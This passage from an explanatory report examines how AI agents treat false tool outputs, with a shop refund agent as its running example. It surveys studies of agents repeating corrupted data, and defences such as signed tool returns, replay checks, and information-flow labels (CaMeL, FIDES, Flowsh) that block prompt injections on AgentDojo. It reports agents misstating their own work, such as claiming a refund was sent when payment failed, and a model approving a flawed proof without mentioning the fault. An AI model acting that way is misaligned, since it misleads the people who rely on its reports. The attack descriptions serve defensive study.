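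Whether an agent reacts depends heavily on how a tool fails. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models through 1,920 trials of multi-step tasks such as booking travel and managing files. In some trials a tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, and in others it returned a value of the normal type with the wrong content, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of those with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where Kraishan had planted no fault, partly because the test software itself produces real errors. Much of the 58.8% may therefore have had little to do with the wrong value.

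More reasoning did not solve this. Kraishan compared models that reason at length with ordinary versions from the same families. The reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next step 10.4 points more often, but recovered about equally well. Zhang and colleagues found that one small model failed more often when it expressed more uncertainty at the first step. A cautious tone is therefore poor evidence that an agent has discounted what it read.

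An agent can also miss an error because it reads what it expects to find. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a model reviewed a mathematical proof with one faulty step. In some runs, the model restated the step correctly without mentioning the change, then approved the proof. This is nearly the reverse of the Laika case, because the model's own knowledge replaced the text it was given. The result was just as bad, because the person who asked for the review never heard about the fault.

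### When false evidence is worse than none

Zhang and colleagues tested agents with true evidence, misleading evidence and no evidence, allowing them up to eight steps to search for information and answer. The main test was HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. Its F1 score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

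| Test | Model | True evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (F1) | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact checking (% correct) | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Maths with a calculator (% correct) | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, the agent did worse with misleading evidence than with no evidence. GPT-4o scored 52.7 from memory but only 2.8 when the search tool gave it misleading evidence.

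Except in the calculator test, the "misleading" results that Zhang and colleagues returned were paragraphs from the wrong pages, which could be true but did not answer the question. GPT-4o used 7.81 of its eight steps on average when this happened, so it seems to have kept searching until it had almost no steps left. The collapse is probably due in part to agents continuing to use an unhelpful tool, which is a different fault from believing false data. The calculator test is closer to runtime corruption because it returned wrong numbers, typically off by about 10%. The agent still did far worse with these than with no calculator results.

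False evidence did much less damage when the agent could search again and find the truth. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with true evidence throughout, and 39.1 when only the first search was misleading and later searches worked normally. When every search returned plausible pages about the wrong thing, it scored 9.5.

### Why rejecting bad evidence is not enough

Zhang and colleagues built a filter to remove corrupted returns before the agent read them. It drew two results for each query and passed one on only if the two shared enough words. Otherwise the agent got a message that there were no results. With 70% of returns corrupted, the filter accepted 106 of 1,279, and none of the 106 was corrupted.

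Even so, Qwen2.5-7B gained only 5.9 points of F1, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.8. With the filter, both models had to answer from memory much more often. Qwen2.5-7B could do that moderately well, but Llama-3.1-8B scored only 2.9 without evidence.

A short calculation makes the tradeoff clearer. Let T, F and N be a model's scores with true, misleading and no evidence, and let q be the chance that the evidence is true. Using the evidence gives an expected score of qT + (1 − q)F, and ignoring it gives N. Using it is better when

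q > (N − F) / (T − F)

With the HotpotQA scores above, this threshold is about 7% for Llama-3.1-8B, 44% for Qwen2.5-7B and 79% for GPT-4o. The more questions a model can answer without evidence, the more reliable the evidence should be before the model uses it. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the evidence in a run is either all true or all misleading. But it fits the filter's results at 70% corruption, where q is 30%, which is above Llama-3.1-8B's threshold and below Qwen2.5-7B's.

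The same pattern appeared within one model. Zhang and colleagues divided the questions by whether Qwen2.5-7B could answer them from memory. At 70% corruption, the filter raised the model's success rate by 27.8 points on questions it usually answered correctly from memory and lowered the rate by 2.7 points on questions it never did. The 2.7-point drop could easily be chance, and the results did not consistently meet the standard of proof the researchers had set in advance. They treat the results as suggestive, which seems right.

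The refund agent cannot recall from memory whether a parcel arrived. If it rejects the order record, it needs another source, such as the courier's tracking page or a colleague who can phone the depot. It can also wait before acting, which a model answering a quiz usually cannot do. But the shop has to provide these options. An agent that learns to distrust the database and has no other source will either guess or refuse refunds to honest customers.

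### Asking agents to doubt

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions that a developer could add to an agent's prompt. The first told the agent to compare a tool's result with what it already knew. The second told it to seek independent evidence if the result conflicted with its knowledge or the task. The third told it to report any conflict to the user. In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy when the tool was right, and the second is the adoption rate when it was wrong, averaged over six models.

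| Tool | No added instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Summaries | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

The instruction to verify seems to offer the best tradeoff, since it reduced adoption with every tool while barely lowering accuracy. But the reductions are modest, and agents that followed it still repeated 70.0% of the false search answers.

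The instruction to compare had a larger effect in two of the three tests, but it lowered accuracy in both. In web search, nearly all of the drop came from one model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models' accuracy changed by less than a point. Under this instruction, Qwen3-30B came across the planted answer on only 204 of the 418 questions, compared with about 378 in an ordinary run. The instruction probably led it to answer from memory without searching, and its answers from memory were right only 42.3% of the time.

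The test of the verify instruction was also hard, because an agent that searched again got results with the same false answer, and an agent that reran its code got numbers altered by the same factor. In the shop, this would be like checking a false order status by reloading the same page. A suspicious enough agent could have detected that the code tool was altering numbers by asking it to print the number 1. The instruction might well work better where the agent can reach an uncorrupted source.

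Yang and colleagues also attached reliability labels to the false search results and told agents to take the labels into account. Average adoption was 70.3% with the label "low", 74.9% with "high" and 75.4% with no label. The "low" label may have made so little difference because every result in a search had the same label, leaving the agent with no better option. When the prompt did not mention the labels, they had no clear effect. Yang and colleagues tested labels only on false results, so their effect on correct results is unknown. An agent could plausibly reject a true result mistakenly labeled "low". The researchers also tried further training and direct changes to the models' internal activity, with limited or inconsistent gains.

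### Checks that an agent cannot skip

A developer can request a check in the prompt or enforce one in the program that runs the agent. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) compared these approaches on 31 maths problems with two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In each corrupted trial, a hidden program replaced one tool result with a plausible wrong one. Some agents had no special check. Others could choose to call a reviewer, which was either a fresh copy of the model or a test that used different mathematics. When the check was mandatory, the program stopped the agent at its first answer and told it to review its reasoning and tool use before submitting again.

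| Check | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Optional review by a fresh copy | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Optional test by different mathematics | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| Mandatory review | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The figures are accuracy on corrupted trials. Without corruption, both models had solved every graded problem with no check at all.

The optional reviewers failed mainly because agents rarely used them. Agents asked the fresh copy for a review in 7 of 54 corrupted trials and ran the mathematical test in 19 of 55. The final answer was right in 25 of those 26 trials. Agents may have used the reviewers mostly when an error was easy to see, so the reviewers might do worse if they checked every answer.

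The mandatory review also led each model to wrongly challenge a correct tool result in 1 of 31 clean trials, though neither lost any accuracy.

A score of 100% is less impressive because the set-up made recovery easy. Only one call per trial returned a false value, so an agent could get the true value by repeating the call, as happened in 11 of the 55 mandatory trials. Most of the problems were also simple enough to solve without a tool. In one, Sonnet had to evaluate 2x² − 2 at x = 3, received 88/5 from the tool, and worked out that the answer was 16. Neither method would help with a parcel whose record is wrong every time the agent reads it.

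By contrast, adding a line to the prompt that asked agents to check each result did not change how often they noticed faults in Kraishan's test. That test also used Claude Haiku 4.5, but with different tasks and a different measure of success. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent can easily overlook a line at the start of a long task, while a review at the end is the only thing it has to do at that moment. A shop could have its program require a review before each payment instead of relying on the agent to ask for one.

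### Newer models and real actions

Much of this evidence comes from small or older models. The strongest model Zhang and colleagues used was GPT-4o, from 2024, and most of the 14 models in the main tests by Yang and colleagues are small or low-cost. To see whether stronger models do better, Yang and colleagues ran 90 of the search questions on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Adoption rates were between 48.9% and 59.3%, and override rates were between 33.3% and 40.0%. These rates are better than the average of the 14 models, but the four models still gave up at least a third of the answers they had right. Ninety questions are too few to rank the four models reliably.

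*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on office work and software tasks. It altered one of the agent's inputs at a time, such as the user's request, a policy document, an earlier summary or a tool description. Every model scored lower on both sets of tasks. On office work, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 85.5 to 80.6 and Claude Opus 5's from 81.0 to 68.2. But many of the changes removed information or added irrelevant text, so the drops don't measure trust in false data alone.

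Xu and colleagues also read 30 failed runs by one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on tasks it had completed when they were unaltered. The model never remarked that anything might be wrong in 27 of the runs, and it did not suspect in any of them that someone had altered its input. This is quite unlike the Qwen models that calculated the right answer and then ignored it. The difference in tasks is a likely reason, since a model can check a sum by redoing it but cannot check a company's policy document that way.

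Studies disagree about whether the problem shrinks as models improve. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average, but the overall link between capability and robustness was weak. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer false tool outputs, though not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026), however, found that stronger models copied their tool's output more completely. The tool was a graph neural network, a program that makes predictions about items from the links between them. Stronger models may be better both at spotting wrong facts and at following tools they have been told to use. None of these experiments covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since released.

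The larger gap is between answers and actions. Most of these tests score what an agent writes at the end, but an agent that answers well may still act badly. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 correctly judged 97.7% of proposed actions but completed only 60.3% of tasks in which it had to gather the evidence and take one action itself. Timing also matters more for actions. A reader who sees a warning beside a false answer can check it, but by the time the refund agent mentions its doubts in its closing message, it has already paid out the $80.

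## Checking where data came from

Before a model reads a parcel's status, the software around it can check where the status came from. The provenance of a piece of data is the record of its origin and of what people and programs have done to it since. Engineers use two main tools to check it. A digital signature lets a program confirm who sent the data and that nobody has altered it. An integrity label records how far to trust the data and carries over to everything the agent computes from it.

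### A signed tool return, step by step

Suppose the shop's courier runs a tracking service that signs its answers. The courier keeps a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only someone with the private key can make one. When the refund agent asks about a parcel, the exchange goes like this:

1. The agent's software sends the order number and a nonce, which is a random number that it has never used before.
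2. The courier's service writes an answer containing the order number, the parcel's status and declared value, the time of the last scan, the time of the reply and the nonce.
3. The service computes a hash of the answer, a short value that depends on every character in it.
4. It signs the hash with the private key, then sends the answer and the signature.
5. The agent's software computes the hash of the answer it received and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.
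6. It checks that the key belongs to a courier the shop trusts, that the nonce is the one it sent and that the reply is recent.
7. If every check succeeds, it adds the answer to the model's context.

Suppose someone intercepts the answer and changes the declared value from $80 to $90. With SHA-256, a standard method that produces a 64-character hash, changing one digit will change about 60 of those characters. The signature no longer matches, so the software rejects the answer at step 5. The attacker can compute the new hash, because the method is public, but cannot sign it without the private key. A plain checksum doesn't protect against this, because an attacker who changes the data can replace the checksum too.

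Harmless differences can also change a hash. Two programs might write the same price as 80 and 80.0, or put the same fields in a different order. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposal for signing the replies of language models that companies offer online, deals with this by converting equivalent records to identical text before hashing them. This method would also suit a tracking service that returns records in JSON, a common format for web data.

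AEX signs a hash of the request along with a hash of the reply. This stops anyone from passing off a genuine answer about one parcel as the answer about another. The requester can also require a signature, and a service that cannot sign should then report an error instead of sending an unsigned reply. If a trusted program along the route has to change the reply, for example to remove a phone number, it adds a signed receipt for the change.

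In Guan's tests, these checks took a median of between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds, although everything ran on one computer with a simulated service. Deciding whose keys to trust is harder. A fraudster can publish a public key as easily as a courier can, so Guan requires the verifier to have its own rule for which signers to accept, such as a fixed list.

### Replaying an old return

An old answer can pass the signature check unaltered. Suppose the courier truthfully signs "lost in transit" on Monday, then finds the parcel and delivers it on Wednesday. On Thursday the customer asks for a refund, and an accomplice who kept Monday's answer sends it to the agent in place of a new one. Monday's answer passes the check because its hash is correct and the courier did sign it.

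The nonce exposes the replay, because the agent's software chose a new nonce on Thursday and the old reply contains Monday's. The shop can also catch the replay by rejecting replies more than a few minutes old. AEX makes the nonce optional to ease adoption by existing services, but a shop that left it out would have to rely on the reply times.

The same checks catch an innocent version of the problem, in which a system returns a stored copy of Monday's answer on Thursday.

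### Receipts for tools and memory

Most tools do not sign their outputs, so *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) places a separate program between the agent and its tools. The program signs a receipt for each call, recording the arguments, a hash of the output, whether the tool ran and whether it succeeded. The agent never holds the signing key, so a manipulated model cannot forge a receipt. In Maxwell's tests, the system rejected all 200 altered receipts and also rejected receipts replayed from another session.

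Epistemic Guard applies the same idea to stored memory. Each proposed entry has one of seven origins, such as an explicit statement by the user, a verified tool result or the model's own narration. The system provides no way to sign the model's narration or untrusted text from tools, and the database refuses unsigned entries. In a test, the system accepted all 200 authorised entries and blocked all 100 unauthorised ones, half of them narration and half with forged keys. The test entries came with their origins already assigned, so the result shows that Epistemic Guard enforces the origins it receives, but not that a busy system would always assign the right ones.

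This gate should stop the refund agent from saving its own guess that a courier never obtains signatures. A customer's lie might still be saved as an explicit user statement, but the entry would record its source, so a later reader could tell that it was only the customer's claim.

The receipts can also be used to check an agent's own claims. An agent may tell a customer that it has sent a refund when the payment failed, and a colleague or another agent may later rely on that message. Epistemic Guard compares such claims with the receipts. In 60 live runs it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims, but it also flagged 13 of the 34 sound messages, partly because it did not recognise the names of some tools.

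### Labels that follow the data

A signature covers one piece of data as it arrived. If the agent combines a signed price with a customer's estimate of the damage, no signature covers the result. Integrity labels, an idea much older than AI agents, deal with this case.

Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, set out rules to keep unreliable data from flowing into reliable data. Military computer security already had rules to keep secrets from flowing to people without clearance. Biba gave each program and file an integrity level. Under his strict policy, a program may not read data below its own level or write data above it. Under a looser policy, called low-water-mark, a program may read anything, but reading lower-level data drops the program to that data's level. Windows Vista later ran Internet Explorer at a low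 integrity level to keep a website that took over the browser from changing system files.

Recent systems for agents work much like the low-water-mark policy. The simplest have two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the rule for a value z that an agent derives from x and y:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

Here ℓ is the label of a value and ⊔ returns the less trusted of two labels, so a result is trusted exactly when both inputs are trusted. A high-stakes action, such as a payment, goes ahead only if the decision to take it and all of its arguments are labeled T.

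Labels can also list everyone who might have written to a piece of data, and combining two values then merges their lists. A refund amount that depends on a clerk's price and a customer's damage estimate would have the label {clerk, customer}, and the shop could refuse to make any payment whose label includes a customer.

A program outside the model enforces these rules, whereas Yang and colleagues showed reliability labels to models, and those labels had little effect.

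However, the labels are hard to apply to a language model's output because, unlike with a program that adds two numbers, nobody can reliably tell which inputs produced it. The safe assumption is that everything in the model's context mattered. Once an agent reads a single untrusted email, everything it does afterwards is therefore untrusted, and if payments require trusted data, it can no longer pay anyone.

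### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. Both build on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL, the system it extends. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model, which cannot give the planner instructions, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs. An interpreter then runs the program, calls the tools and tags each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. A command hidden in an email therefore never reaches the planner. It can still change an extracted value, such as the amount of a refund, and the interpreter has to use the tags to keep that value out of a payment.

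Researchers often test such systems on AgentDojo, which simulates office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted prompt injections. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all these attacks and performed comparably on the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the design to teams of agents, where injected content can reach both the agent that queries a database and the agent in charge.

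*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIDES. Its planner can read the trusted parts of a tool return, but FIDES replaces each untrusted part with a variable name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents, or have a quarantined model answer a question about them. The table gives results with GPT-4o. It shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the last column counts successful attacks in a separate test.

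| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The label checks stopped every attack with or without FIDES. FIDES mainly reduced how much useful work the checks blocked, but the agent still completed only about half of the banking tasks. Many of those tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. Better models help. With FIDES, the agent completed 68% of the travel tasks using OpenAI's o1, up from 41% using GPT-4o.

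The zeros depend on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would be, while a shop would have to guess. They also did not count some attacks that changed a text without changing the agent's plan. That is reasonable in a study of prompt injection, but a false record can cause harm in the same way.

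FIDES also has an exception that is much riskier for false data than for injected commands. A policy may let a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text influence an important action, because a single "yes" or "no" cannot contain a hidden instruction. But the answer can still be false. If a customer's email falsely claims that a parcel never arrived, and the quarantined model therefore answers "no" to "Did the parcel arrive?", the shop loses $80 to a fraudulent refund.

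*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a similar gap in CaMeL. It says CaMeL fully enforces two properties: the agent's actions come from the user's instructions, and data goes only where policy allows. But CaMeL does not protect the model's judgement from misleading content that contains no instructions, and it assumes that tools are honest.

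### What labels cost in 2026

A label is of little use if it disappears when an agent saves a file. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a system for agents that work through typed commands, stores the label with each file. If an agent makes notes from a customer's email and another session opens them a month later, the notes are still labelled untrusted. When a command would break a rule, Flowsh holds back the command's effect and asks a person to approve it.

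Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive set-up that required approval for every action it could not guarantee was safe. Both used the model GPT-6.2 Sol. On office-type tasks, Flowsh cut approval requests from 6.7 to 1.2 per completed task, but the completion rate fell from 96.1% to 88.2%. On a benchmark of programming and system tasks, requests fell from 9.7 to 0.4 per completed task, and the completion rate fell from 77.5% to 67.8%. Flowsh also took 17% to 34% longer.

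The test used an ideal approver, which refused every action that came from an attack and approved everything else. People are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as requests accumulate. Fewer requests may lead to better decisions, but nobody has tested this with Flowsh.

They also ran the office tasks with nobody available to approve anything. None of the 40 attacks succeeded, even though the test gave the attacker full control of the model's output once it had read the planted text. But Flowsh completed only 58.8% of the ordinary tasks. It succeeded in all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but in only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Without an approver, Flowsh therefore mostly hinders work that depends on information from outsiders, such as refunds.

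### Labels on the refund agent

FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted by default, which makes sense for an assistant that works for its user. The refund agent works for the shop and its users are customers, so the shop has to change that default and label customers' messages and photographs untrusted (U). It labels its refund policy, price list and payment records trusted (T), along with any tracking answer with the courier's valid signature.

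A customer writes that a parcel never came and asks for a $95 refund to a new account. Under the strict rule, even the customer's choice of order is untrusted, and so is any record the agent uses it to look up. The shop has to make an exception, which security researchers call an endorsement. The shop could let customers pick from a list of their own orders and treat that choice as trusted, since a customer can do little harm by picking the wrong order.

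The agent then gets the status "lost in transit" from the courier, the price of $80 from the order table and the original card from the payment record. All three have the label T, so the program sends $80 to that card. If the agent had tried to send $95 or use the new account, the program would have refused, because those values came from the customer's message.

A claim for a broken vase is harder to check, because no trusted record shows the damage and the only evidence may be the customer's photograph. The shop can send every such claim to an employee, or it can treat photographs as trusted for small amounts and accept some fraud.

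### How far vendors sign

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the documentation of four large AI providers as of 22 May 2026. Anthropic signs the reasoning that Claude produces before an answer, so that its service can recognise the reasoning as genuine when a developer's program sends it back. Google does something similar for Gemini, and its signatures also cover the model's requests to call tools. OpenAI checks that tool requests have the right structure, and Amazon keeps audit logs, but neither signs individual calls.

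Anthropic's and Google's signatures therefore cover what the model writes but not what a tool sends back, which is where the refund agent gets its false status. Ansari also found that no provider offers the stronger form of signing that an outside party could verify, and that none signs the document collections that models search. The model writes the citations in its answers, so a citation does not prove that the cited document is unaltered.

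Research has a similar gap. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that few reported tamper-protected records. AEX and Epistemic Guard are meant to fill this gap, but both are early prototypes tested on local machines. A shop that wants signed tracking data today would probably have to arrange it directly with the courier.

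### A valid signature on a false record

A signature shows who issued a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true. Maxwell acknowledges that if a faulty or dishonest tool reports success when it has failed, it produces a false receipt with a valid signature. Labels have the same limit, because T means that the shop trusts the source, which can still be wrong.

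The timing of the signature also matters. If the shop's database signs each answer when it is sent, and an intruder has already changed "delivered" to "lost", the false status will get a valid signature. A signature can expose the change only if the courier signs the status at the time of the scan and the shop stores that signature with the record. The table assumes both.

| How the status became false | Would a signature reveal it? | Would labels block the payment? |
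|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes "delivered" to "lost" | Yes | No |
| A customer falsely reports a loss | No | Yes, if the status keeps the customer's label |
| A clerk marks the wrong parcel as lost | No | No |
| The courier finds the parcel after the clerk has marked it lost | No | No |
| An agent saves its own wrong guess | No | Yes, if the entry keeps the agent's label |

Neither method catches the clerk's mistake, and the agent could discover it only by consulting another source. Provenance still helps the shop correct its records. If a depot scanner turns out to be faulty, the shop can find every status that the scanner signed and check those parcels first.

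### Timestamps and expiry

A valid signature does not show that a record is still correct. If a customer's address was correct when a clerk signed it in 2016, the signature can still be valid in 2026, long after the customer has moved.

A timestamp helps only if it refers to the right event. AEX replies can include the time of signing and an expiry time, and Epistemic Guard can reject receipts above a set age. Both measure the age of the message. A database can sign a reply this morning that contains the address from 2016, and the reply will pass the nonce and freshness checks. The signed data must also include when someone last observed the fact, which is why the courier's answer included the time of the last scan as well as the time of the reply.

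The shop can then set an expiry rule for each kind of fact. Suppose 2% of the parcels still marked lost turn up each day. If a "lost" status was right to begin with, the chance that it is still right after n days is 0.98ⁿ, or about 96% after two days and 94% after three. A shop that wants to be at least 95% sure should stop relying on the status after two days.

An expired status may still be true. In this example, a three-day-old "lost" status is correct 94% of the time, so refusing the refund would usually be a mistake. The agent should ask the courier again and wait for the answer before it pays.

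Copying can hide a record's age. If an agent summarises Monday's status on Thursday, the summary is a new document with Thursday's date. A system can solve this by treating dates like integrity labels, so that anything the agent computes takes the oldest observation date among its inputs. FIDES could do this because it can track any labels that have an order and a rule for combining two of them. The summary would then count as three days old, and the agent would have to ask the courier again before paying.

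## Checking one source against another

An agent cannot tell from signatures and labels that a clerk marked the wrong parcel as lost, but it might catch the mistake by checking a second source. This check is less useful if the second source is likely to contain the same mistake.

### What a second source is worth

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the shop's customer accounts is fraudulent. A program that reads payment histories flags every fraudulent account, but it also flags 1% of the honest ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged account is fraudulent. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of fraud divided by the probability of honesty:

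odds after the flag = odds before × P(flag | fraud) / P(flag | honest)

Before the flag, the odds that an account is fraudulent are 1 to 999. A flag is 100 times as likely for a fraudulent account as for an honest one, so the odds become 100 to 999, a probability of 100/1,099, or 9.1%. Most flagged accounts are still honest because honest accounts are so much more common.

The shop then adds a program that checks delivery addresses and has the same error rates as the payment program. If the two programs' errors are independent, the new program's flag multiplies the odds by 100 again, to 10,000 to 999, and the probability of fraud rises to 90.9%. But if the new program copies the payment program's results, it was certain to flag the account too, whether or not the account was honest, so the odds don't change and the probability stays at 9.1%.

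Many real sources fall in between. The table shows what happens when the address program repeats some share of the payment program's false alarms.

| Share of false alarms repeated | Chance of fraud after both flags |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 90.9% |
| 10% | 50.0% |
| 50% | 16.7% |
| 100% (a copy) | 9.1% |

A second program that repeats even one in ten of the first program's false alarms is a much less useful check than one whose errors are independent of the first's. Two good sources will agree most of the time because both are right, so frequent agreement does not mean their errors are related.

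An agent cannot tell from two reports alone whether their errors are independent. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be lost or delivered, and two sources that are each right 90% of the time both show it as lost. If one source copied the other, the probability that the parcel is lost is 90%. If their errors are independent, it is 98.8%. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that, in general, no fixed rule that uses only the reports can give the right probability in both situations, so the agent also needs to know where each report came from.

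### Copies that look like confirmation

Databases often get their data from the same source. For example, a shop's order table and a courier's tracking page may both take a parcel's status from the same depot scanner. If the scanner records the wrong status, both will show it, and an agent won't find the error by comparing them.

Websites copy each other too. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) linked 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection, so many matching articles were missing. In 150 linked pairs that the researchers labelled, the most common reasons for the match were a shared news-agency story (52 pairs) and having the same owner (40). Another 27 pairs were false matches.

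They then tested whether language models treat copies of a claim as confirmation of it. Each model judged 80 false claims about invented people, so it had no prior knowledge to use. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, labelled as one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
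| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

A model that counted sources correctly would have about the same figure in all three columns. The two small models' figures differed widely between columns. For the Gemini models, the rise from one report to three could be chance, but Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the label. It also rejected every true claim that carried the label, although it accepted most claims from a single unlabelled report. These are not the newest models, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested discounted exact repetition.

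Agents built on the same model share its errors, and using different models does not fully solve this. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) cites an experiment by Kohli in which nine AI judges from seven model families gave about as much information as two independent votes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* adds that a model is more likely to adopt an outside error when it already rates that wrong answer as plausible. A second copy of the refund agent is therefore a poor check on the first copy's mistakes.

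A standard formula, quoted by Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gives a sense of the loss. If the errors of k sources follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and each pair has correlation ρ, the sources are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, three sources are worth 1.5 and ten are worth 1.8. No number of them is worth more than 2.

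Asking the same tool again can be the weakest check. The faulty calculator that Zhang and colleagues used gave the same wrong answer each time it received the same sum, so a second request would have seemed to support the wrong answer.

### Correcting for copies

One remedy is to remove copied reports before they reach the model. Metales and colleagues used a program that links articles with many five-word sequences in common, and gave the model only the earliest report in each group. In a simulated news stream, this lowered models' acceptance rate for copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points, and for true claims by at most 4.2 points.

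That program fails on reworded text. When three language models each rewrote 200 articles, it linked none of the rewrites to the originals. Metales and colleagues therefore measured how many of a report's names, numbers and quotations were new. This method identified between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, but only 17% of articles that journalists had based on the same source, since journalists usually add their own details. Neither method deals with separate sources that collude to make the same false claim.

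Requiring two separate groups of reports, with no model to judge the claim, is also risky. The program misses about 8% of lightly edited copies and treats each one it misses as a new source. If an attacker sends ten copies, there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) that the program misses at least one.

A developer could instead tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this with puzzles in which two sources gave three reports each. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated how closely one source's reports were linked. Counting each source once was correct when its reports were pure copies, but it discarded good evidence when their errors were independent, because each report should then have counted in full.

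Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly in all 744 puzzles with independent errors. Their probability estimates were almost perfect without it but typically about 21 percentage points off with it. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when the errors were independent and better when the reports were copies. The instruction therefore makes most sense when a developer knows that the reports are copies and has seen the model overcount them.

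### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had two sensors that measured its angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when this angle seemed too steep, but it used only one of the two sensors on any flight.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee traced the difference to a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. MCAS acted on the left sensor's reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

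Five months later, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the left sensor's reading reached 74.5 degrees while the right sensor's never exceeded 15.3. The investigators later blamed an electrical fault, whereas the US National Transportation Safety Board thought that an object, probably a bird, had struck the sensor. Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the false reading whichever explanation is correct.

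The Indonesian report lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. The US House transport committee criticised this design in its 2020 final report. It also found that the cockpit alert for sensor disagreement did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft. Even a working alert would only have informed the pilots, since MCAS did not use it.

Boeing's redesigned software compares both sensors and switches MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2020 review. The disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong, but the software can switch MCAS off anyway because pilots can fly without it. Similarly, a refund agent can hold the payment and pass the case to an employee if the order table shows "lost" but the tracking page shows "delivered".

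### Voting among three or more

With three sources, a system can accept the answer that most of them give. If each source is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35.2%.

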